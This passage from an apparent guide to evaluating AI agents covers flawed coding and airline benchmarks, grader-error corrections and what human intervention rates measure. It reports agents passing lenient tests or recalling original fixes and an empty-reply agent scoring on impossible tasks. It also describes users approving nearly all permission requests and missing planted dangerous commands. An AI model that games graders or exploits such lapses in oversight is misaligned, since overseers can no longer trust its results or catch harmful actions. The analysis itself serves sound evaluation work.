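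The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 often failed them. Flawed tests are a common reason for failing, so these tasks aren't representative of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks with flawed tests make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and this is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. Those 362 probably contain few tests that reject every reasonable solution, because o3 passed them consistently. But they could easily contain tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would miss.

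An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the remaining differences between models' scores could be a poor measure of their skill. Some agents also passed tasks they shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made the company suspect contamination.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, well below OpenAI's estimate of at least 16.4%. The two may have counted different things as errors, but reviewers also find more faults when they can see how a strong model's attempts fail. The developers who screened the tasks in 2024 did not have o3's 64 attempts to examine.

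OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

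An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because "broken" also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, by satisfying lenient tests, guessing what strict ones required or remembering the original fix.

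### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Software maintainers expect a patch to do more than pass the tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three of the benchmark's 12 projects account for 95 of its 500 tasks.

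The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of them, and METR included the 31 others to look for patches the tests had wrongly failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a usable fix.

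METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, and standards change, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be accepted.

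The size of the gap depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. At the ends of that interval, the gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so the maintainers were stricter than the tests either way. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch by an agent as one by a person. That might not hold if they recognised some of the old human patches.

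Many of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the bug even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection differed between models. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models, so the tests overstated its performance more.

METR warns that the result doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be different for current ones. METR found some evidence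 that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it included only models that had been the best of their time.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one task. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 82 tasks have serious flaws. OpenAI examined whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR examined whether they had. If an agent writes a bad patch for a task with unfair tests, the failing grade is still right. With so few tasks in METR's check, the true share with an acceptable failing patch could also be as high as 19%.

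### When the task itself is faulty

Even a perfect grader can't make a benchmark valid if its tasks don't require the skill they are supposed to test. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a passing grade means that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if agents with the skill being tested can complete the task and agents without it can't. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

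τ-bench, the source of the simulated airline help desk, is their best-known example. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and makes changes that the company's policy allows. In 38% of the airline tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't permit changes, and the right response is to refuse. The grader checks this by confirming that the database hasn't changed.

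An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it can pass the impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned empty replies, and it passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. An agent that prints the whole database would pass another 2%, because for those tasks the grader only checks whether the reply contains a piece of database text. In τ-bench's retail tasks, only 6% of which are impossible, an agent that does nothing scores far lower.

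Which kind of validity the do-nothing agent violates is unclear. Zhu and colleagues first use it as an example of poor task validity, because it passed without knowing any airline rules, but their detailed assessment lists it under checks for outcome validity. Either way, the remedy is to run an agent that does nothing before trusting the benchmark. This takes almost no effort and provides a baseline for comparing other agents' scores. Running a program that follows a known correct solution is just as useful, since a task that it fails is probably broken.

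Kirgis and colleagues later found errors in the opposite direction on the same airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks on which better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the logs, without seeing the grades, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

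- Nine had a stored answer that contradicted the policy the agent had to follow.
- Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had mistakes in the database or the grading.

Excluding these tasks raised the share of tasks that a model passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. This implies that the models had passed only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks in all five attempts, on average. Dropping that half of the tasks would have nearly doubled the score whether they were broken or merely hard, so the claim that the benchmark understated the agents' ability depends on the manual check. The search was also designed to find undeserved failures, and a similar search for undeserved passes might have removed some of the remaining tasks.

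Agents that do very little get credit on impossible requests, and agents that follow the policy lose credit when the stored answer is wrong. These errors don't cancel out, and together they probably make weak and strong agents look more alike than they are.

### Automated audits of benchmarks

Auditing every task by hand takes many expert hours, so researchers have started to use AI agents for it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). ABA uses an agent based on Claude to read a task's instructions, files and tests and report any flaws, with evidence for each. It can also read logs of earlier attempts. ABA reported at least one major flaw in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it audited, which came from 168 benchmarks.

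| Type of benchmark | Tasks with a reported major flaw |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

Benchmarks with simple numerical answers did best. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks concerned grading, which often relies on language-model judges and complicated rubrics.

ABA is itself a grader, so it has false alarms and misses. Wang and colleagues measured the misses against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made independently. ABA found 14 of the 21 problems behind those repairs, or 17 if partial matches count. To measure the false alarms, people checked a sample of 56 major flaws that ABA had reported from the task files alone. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. On SWE-bench Verified, where ABA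 also had logs, they fully confirmed 92% of 25 flaws.

These figures allow a rough correction of the 25.7%. If 73% of the flagged tasks are really flawed, ABA has found major flaws in about 19% of all tasks. If it finds only two thirds of the flawed tasks, the true share would be about 28%. The correction is rough because the two accuracy figures come from different benchmarks, versions of Claude and ways of running ABA. The false alarms and misses may nearly cancel out in the total, but deleting every flagged task would still remove many good tasks and miss many flawed ones.

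Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings. As with τ-bench, a higher score doesn't prove that the removed tasks were faulty, so ABA's reports are more useful as a list of tasks for people to check.

### Correct the success rate for grader errors

The formula that estimated the true share of cheating runs can also correct a success rate, if the analyst knows two numbers about the grader:

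- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly failed runs that the grader fails (one minus the false-alarm rate).

Let θ be the true success rate. The runs that pass consist of true successes that the grader recognises and true failures that it misses, so:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

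true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from imperfect test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of a hypothetical agent's 1,000 runs. The agent's estimated true success rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. The 14-point difference arises because the grader passes about 162 runs that failed and fails only about 23 that succeeded.

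| | Runs | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 462 | 438 |
| True failures | 538 | 162 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

People can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by carefully grading a sample of runs themselves and comparing their grades with the grader's, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. The sample needs enough failures as well as successes. If the specificity of 0.70 came from 100 failed runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.61 to 0.79. The formula then gives true success rates from 38% to 53%, before accounting for uncertainty in the sensitivity or the observed rate.

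*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to scientific peer review. A language model decided whether the two comments in each of 65,704 pairs of review comments made a similar point. On pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.87) and 91 of 94 different ones (a specificity of 0.97). The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied data and error rates to get confidence intervals. They note that none of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those pairs.

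### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. The smaller J is, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. A one-point error in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.5 points when J is 0.65 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

Too few labels can make a corrected rate meaningless. In the catalogue study, the specificity estimate for the film collection rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-pass rate. If a grader wrongly passed one of three failures, for example, its estimated false-pass rate would be 33%, and any observed rate below that would give a negative result.

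The correction also assumes the human grades are correct. If the people who label the sample miss the same bugs as the tests do, the corrected rate will be too high. If they disagree with each other as much as METR's maintainers did with earlier decisions, sensitivity and specificity measured from one person's grades will be wrong too. Having several people grade each run at least shows how much they disagree.

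The most serious failure occurs when analysts compare models using grader error rates measured on only one model or pooled across several. In a hypothetical example, a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both Agent A and Agent B. Agent B's mistakes look more convincing, so the grader's specificity is 0.90 for A but only 0.70 for B. The analyst uses the average specificity, 0.80, for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
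|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Observed rate | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| "Corrected" with a specificity of 0.80 | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 50% | 45% |

The wrong agent already leads by about 7 points in the uncorrected results. The shared correction widens that lead to 9 points because it divides the difference by a J of 0.75 without removing the cause of the wrong ranking.

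Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data, though with exam questions rather than agent runs. Language models judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. For one judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and for another it was 0.18 and 0.53. A comparison that assumed each judge had the same error rates on both models confidently favoured the less accurate model. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in J between models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

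Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval far from zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that assuming them is safe, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. There is good reason to expect a difference for agents, given how much more often METR's maintainers objected to the quality of GPT-5's code.

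A method called PPI++ avoids sharing error rates by starting from human grades for the model in question. People grade a random sample of its runs, and the automated grades for all the runs then adjust the result:

estimate = human success rate in the sample + λ × (automated rate for all runs − automated rate in the sample)

Suppose people grade 100 of the 1,000 runs and find 48 successes, while the automated grader passes 62 of the same 100 runs and 60% of all the runs. The sample seems slightly easier than the full set. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 48 + (60 − 62) = 46%. In practice, the analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the automated grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades. In Fiedler's simulations, the method stayed reliable as graders got worse, but it generally needs a new set of human grades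 for every model.

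## Work out what a human intervention rate measures

Many claims about agents, such as "people stepped in on only 5% of steps", describe how much help the agent needed during a run, whereas a grade describes how the run ended. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which acts counted as stepping in, what the percentage is a share of, and whether anyone was watching closely enough to step in when something went wrong.

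### Kinds of involvement

People can take part in an agent's work in several ways. The examples in this table come from an invented agent that books business trips.

| Kind | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent or its software | The agent asks before paying for a flight, and the user clicks "yes" |
| Question | The agent | The agent asks whether the user prefers to travel in the morning |
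| Interruption | The user | The user stops the agent while it is comparing hotels |
| Correction | The user | The user explains that the meeting is in a different Cambridge |
| Takeover | The user | The user books the hotel herself |

These kinds of intervention overlap in real logs. An interruption often contains a correction, and refusing an approval request is more like correcting the agent than like granting it.

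Suppose one session's log contains 60 tool calls. The agent asked for approval 12 times, and the user approved 11 requests and refused one. She also answered one question, interrupted the agent twice (once to correct it and once because she already had what she needed) and booked the hotel herself.

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Per 100 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the user did after her first instruction | 16 | 26.7 |
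| Refusals, corrections and takeovers | 3 | 5.0 |
| Interruptions | 2 | 3.3 |

Counting all 16 measures how much the agent relied on the user, while counting only the three refusals, corrections and takeovers measures how often she overruled it. Interruptions are probably the easiest to extract from a log automatically, but here they include one unrelated to a mistake and leave out the refusal and the takeover.

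The product's design also limits how the user can be involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, so it makes little sense to count how often she intervenes in her own work. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments, in which case the log will contain no takeovers, however badly the agent performs.

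Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy on a simple task. A difference between two products' intervention rates may mostly reflect their developers' design choices.

### How the unit changes the figure

The rate depends on the unit, even when everyone agrees on what to count. For example, a hypothetical company uses one agent for coding and another for customer support, and counts how many tool calls a person approved.

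| | Sessions | Calls per session | Total calls | Approved calls | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Support | 90 | 5 | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Both | 100 | — | 1,450 | 990 | 68% |

The 68% is the share of calls that a person approved. If the company instead calculates the share for each session and averages those shares, it gets (10 × 90% + 90 × 20%) / 100 = 27%. The coding sessions make up a tenth of the sessions but more than two thirds of the calls, so they carry much more weight in the first calculation.

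Another common measure is the share of sessions with at least one approval. The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. The share is 100% if a person approved one call in every support session, but 28% if a person approved all five calls in 18 support sessions and none in the other 72.

All of these figures are correct. The share of calls helps estimate how many approval requests the company's staff will have to answer. The average over sessions is closer to what a typical customer or programmer experiences. Reporting only that "people approved 68% of the agents' work" could easily mislead a reader interested in support sessions.

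A rate's unit can also change when one writer summarises another. Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder, a news site, repeated these percentages but described them as shares of "work steps". A turn can contain many steps, such as tool calls. If each turn had 20 tool calls, nine interruptions in 100 turns would be nine in 2,000 calls, or about 0.5%.

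Researchers can also count decisions. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a classifier attribute each decision to Claude or to the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. One instruction at the start of a session can settle several planning decisions, so a user who rarely interrupts may still largely control what gets built, which an intervention rate would not measure.

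### The autonomy index

The autonomy index that AlShikh and colleagues calculated for their simulated agents combines interventions and steps in one number:

autonomy index = 1 − (number of human interventions / total number of steps)

In their example, an audit takes 50 steps and people intervene in five of them, so the index is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. The index is easy to calculate and may be useful for comparing versions of one agent that do the same tasks in similar ways. But the number of steps depends on the agent, and adding trivial steps raises the index.

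| Hypothetical agent, same audit | Steps | Interventions | Autonomy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Rereads each file before using it | 100 | 5 | 0.95 |
| More efficient | 25 | 3 | 0.88 |

The agent that rereads files needs as much help as the original but scores higher. The efficient agent needs less help and scores lowest. An agent that repeats a failing command 50 times would also improve its score if nobody stopped it.

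Developers can change the number of steps without changing the agent's behaviour. One log might record "edit three files" as a single step and another as three. The index also gives every intervention the same weight, so clicking "yes" lowers it as much as spending an hour redoing the agent's work.

Counting interventions per completed task avoids the problem of trivial steps, since the audit counts as one task however many steps the agent takes. But this measure depends on task difficulty, so a fair comparison needs the same tasks or a breakdown by difficulty. Recording how many minutes people spend intervening in each task would also distinguish a click from an hour's work.

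### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the most detailed public sources on how people supervise agents. Its main results use different measures and different data.

| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that appear to have a human in the loop | 73% | 998,481 calls from the public API |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code |
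| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code |
| Interventions per session | 5.4 in August 2025; 3.3 in December | Claude Code, Anthropic's own staff |

**Calls with a human in the loop.** Claude read each call with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and judged whether a person was involved in some way. The 73% therefore doesn't mean people approved 73% of the calls. When Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a person's text may appear in the log only because the agent is moderating or analysing it.

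Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. As hypothetical examples, the true share would be about 66% if a tenth of the calls labelled as having a human in the loop had none, and about 55% if a quarter had none.

But the 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Anthropic can see. A customer's staff may check an agent's work later, in software Anthropic can't access, and Claude would label those calls as having no human involved. The share of calls that a person eventually reviews could therefore exceed 73%.

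The unit matters for risk. In the same sample, only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every session had 125 calls and exactly one was irreversible, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every session would contain an irreversible action.

Some form of human involvement also appeared in fewer calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (67%), than on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more independence.

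Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action. As users gained experience, they were more likely to turn off this requirement, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic thinks new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

That explanation is plausible, and it means the choice of what to count can reverse the trend. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each have a 10-turn session. The new user gets four approval requests per turn, and the experienced user has automatic approval turned on. At the interruption rates in the study, the new user would make 40 approvals and an average of 0.5 interruptions, and the experienced user would make no approvals and an average of 0.9 interruptions. Human involvement is therefore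 98% lower for the experienced user if approvals and interruptions both count, but 80% higher if only interruptions count.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. The people at the far end of the chart are also unusually heavy users. The chart covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits change.

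Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. So roughly a fifth or more of interruptions don't seem to reflect a mistake by the agent.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Questions may prevent mistakes, so training an agent to ask more of them could reduce interruptions while increasing total human involvement. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

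Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that people intervened less because the agent had improved, although Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and which succeeded.

The average could also have fallen because sessions became shorter. If they shrank from 20 turns to 12, the rate would have stayed at about 0.27 interventions per turn while the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study's main text doesn't give the number of turns in these sessions. It also doesn't define "intervention", so it is unclear whether part of the fall came from staff switching off approvals.

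All the data come from one provider, and people may use agents built on other companies' models differently. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting it by hand, although they checked the labels against internal data where they could. The API sample mixes real work with tests. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

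Test traffic could bias the 73% in either direction. An automated evaluation may involve no person, which would lower the share, or it may include a simulated user that Claude misclassifies as a real one, which would raise it. A developer could label each run as a test or real use and report the two separately.

### Why a low rate is ambiguous

People may intervene rarely because the agent makes few mistakes, because they don't notice its mistakes, or because the software seldom asks them anything. A simple formula shows why the rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Let e be the share of steps with an error, d the share of those errors that the person catches and acts on, and u the share of error-free steps on which the person intervenes anyway:

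intervention rate = e × d + (1 − e) × u

Suppose, for simplicity, that u is zero. Agent A makes errors on 2% of its steps, and its user catches 90% of them. Agent B makes errors on 10% of its steps, and its user catches 18% of them. Both agents have an intervention rate of 1.8%. But Agent A's user misses errors on 0.2% of steps and Agent B's user misses them on 8.2%, a roughly 41-fold difference that would matter a great deal in a risk estimate.

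There is good evidence that people miss things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove inattention. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to consider some kinds of request more carefully than others.

A stronger test is to plant an error and measure how often people catch it. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

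The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, who may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, the decline within sessions is what you would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

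The usual rejection rate would barely reveal such a problem. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 permission requests are dangerous, and users reject 300 of the 10,000. At the testers' rate, they would catch one or two of the ten dangerous requests. If they caught all ten and otherwise behaved the same, the rejection rate would rise only from 3% to about 3.1%, because nearly all the rejections are of requests that aren't dangerous.

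People also have less attention for each agent when they run several at once. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time per workday of human labour, and that more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. If a researcher moves from one agent to four and still steps in five times a day, interventions per agent fall by 75%, whether or not the agents' work improves.

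Default settings can affect the intervention rate even more directly. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The number of approvals per session should therefore fall sharply from that date, even if neither the model nor the users change. The remaining approvals will also come disproportionately from sessions where something went wrong, so they aren't comparable with earlier ones.

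Further data could help determine which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competence | Independent graders find few errors in runs where nobody stepped in |
| Inattention | People miss planted errors, approve long commands within a second, or never open the files they approve |
| Permissive default | The rate changes abruptly when the default does, and users see few requests per session |

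A log should record opportunities to intervene as well as interventions. A user who refused none of 40 requests and a user who received no requests both have zero refusals, but only the first case provides any evidence about the user's judgement. The log should also record the permission mode and the date of any change to it.

A change of default can serve as a natural experiment. Users who had already set their own default kept it when the standard one changed in August, so an analyst could compare the change in their interruptions and errors with the change in everyone else's. People who change their settings probably differ from those who don't, so randomly assigning the default to new users would give a more reliable answer.

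Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but the results with planted commands support its argument against these rules. Showing that people can intervene when it matters requires separate evidence, because a low intervention rate is equally consistent with a user who could step in at any moment and one who has left the room.

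### Steps between interventions in deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers instead of analysing logs. They analysed the 86 of 306 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot, and also interviewed 20 teams. Developers of 60 systems reported how many steps their system carried out before a person had to intervene. The number was at most 10 for 68% of these systems and fewer than five for 47%.

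The survey behind this result counted systems, not calls or sessions, so a system with a few hundred users had the same weight as one with a million. The result can therefore be consistent with reports of agents working alone for long periods, although the two seem to conflict. In the interviews, developers also said they deliberately limited the number of steps because problems were complex, planning was unpredictable and long runs took time. So the figure mostly reflects how developers design their products, not how many steps the agents could have completed correctly without a person.

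If a system stops for a person at least once every 10 steps, its autonomy index can't exceed 0.9. If the limit were raised to 20 steps, the same model could score up to 0.95.

Human involvement was common in evaluation too. Of the 31 systems whose developers answered that question, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct. This is the share of systems that use human checking. It doesn't measure how often people checked, so it isn't an intervention rate. In some of the interviewed teams, the agent only recommends an action and an engineer carries it out. A log of such an agent might contain no interruptions even though a person takes every consequential step.

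The sample is small, and it isn't random because many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks or through events on building agents. Even a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 80% for the 68% figure. The responses also date from July to October 2025. Pan and colleagues recommend treating such patterns as qualitative evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

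### Interventions in successful tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in the previous six months, over half of its agents' successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The tasks came from OpenAI's own researchers, and an agent acting as a classifier judged whether each one succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

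This rate covers only successful tasks, so it may differ from the share of all such tasks in which people intervened. Two invented sets of 100 tasks show how much the difference could matter.

| | Researchers give up early | Researchers try to rescue failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 40 | 40 |
| Successes with an intervention | 22 (55%) | 22 (55%) |
| Failures with an intervention | 12 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
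| All tasks with an intervention | 34% | 76% |
| Success rate when someone intervened | 65% | 29% |
| Success rate when nobody intervened | 27% | 75% |

Both sets fit OpenAI's statement. In one, tasks with an intervention succeeded more than twice as often as the others, and in the other they succeeded less than half as often. Neither pattern shows what the interventions achieved, because people choose when to step in and may do so mainly on tasks that look promising or mainly on tasks that are going badly.

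The statement does set an upper limit on how often the agents succeeded alone. If over half of the successes involved an intervention, then with a success rate of 40%, the agents completed fewer than 20 of every 100 tasks unaided. A reader who saw only the 40% might mistake it for the rate at which agents succeed unsupervised.

The figure doesn't show how many of the successful tasks would have failed without help, either. An intervention could be a crucial correction or a brief suggestion that made no difference. OpenAI could find out by having agents repeat a random sample of these tasks without intervention.

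### When a laboratory rates its own agents

For its own AI research and development, Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude "leads". In September 2026 it reported a share of 26%, up from under 1% in February. Claude can lead a project while people supervise it and intervene several times a day, so the 26% can't be converted into an intervention rate, and the other 74% isn't the share of work that needed help.

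Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model reading a log might give Claude too much credit, for example for an idea that a researcher had suggested in a meeting. Changing the rating model between February and August could also change the result. Outside reviewers could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of work from both months with the same rubric, without knowing which month each item came from.

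Anthropic had earlier surveyed its staff about their use of its models and cited the results in its February 2026 risk report. In an outside review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The newer index doesn't rely on a staff survey, so these criticisms don't apply to it directly, but they show how much an internal figure can depend on details that a headline leaves out.

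### The precedent of self-driving cars

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report a similar measure, called "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined these as deactivations of the autonomous mode after a detected failure of the technology or when safe operation required it. Switching to manual control just to park for lunch would not normally count. Under a similar rule, many interruptions in Claude Code wouldn't count either.

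The definition makes the number more relevant to safety, but someone has to judge whether the driver needed to take over for safety. Cautious drivers take over earlier and more often than confident ones, so a company could reduce its disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous.

Distance has the same weakness as steps. Suppose a car has one disengagement per 10,000 miles on motorways and one per 1,000 miles in cities. It would average about 5,300 miles between disengagements if a company drove 90% of its test miles on motorways, but only about 1,100 if the company drove 90% of them in cities.

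The reports also covered only part of the driving. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports exclude simulations, and companies don't have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits. If a company moves its most reliable cars from testing to deployment, the average disengagement rate for its remaining test cars could rise even though no car has changed.

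The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events", including the notices that police issue when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described the draft rules as moving from annual disengagement reports to incident reports. On 28 April 2026, the department announced that it had adopted its new regulations, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

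The comparison with software agents has limits. A test driver watches one car and may have seconds to react, while a programmer can often review an agent's work before anyone uses it. Miles are also a more standard unit than tool calls. But a developer could similarly report harmful or unauthorised actions by its agents, whether or not anyone stepped in. Someone would have to find those actions, for example by auditing a random sample of logs. If users stopped paying attention, the audited figure would tend to get worse, even as the intervention rate appeared to improve.

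## Turn the records into a risk estimate

Even a correct failure rate describes only the runs in the dataset. To estimate risk, an analyst also needs to know how many tasks the agent will get and how many of its failures people or software will catch. The simplest calculation multiplies the three:

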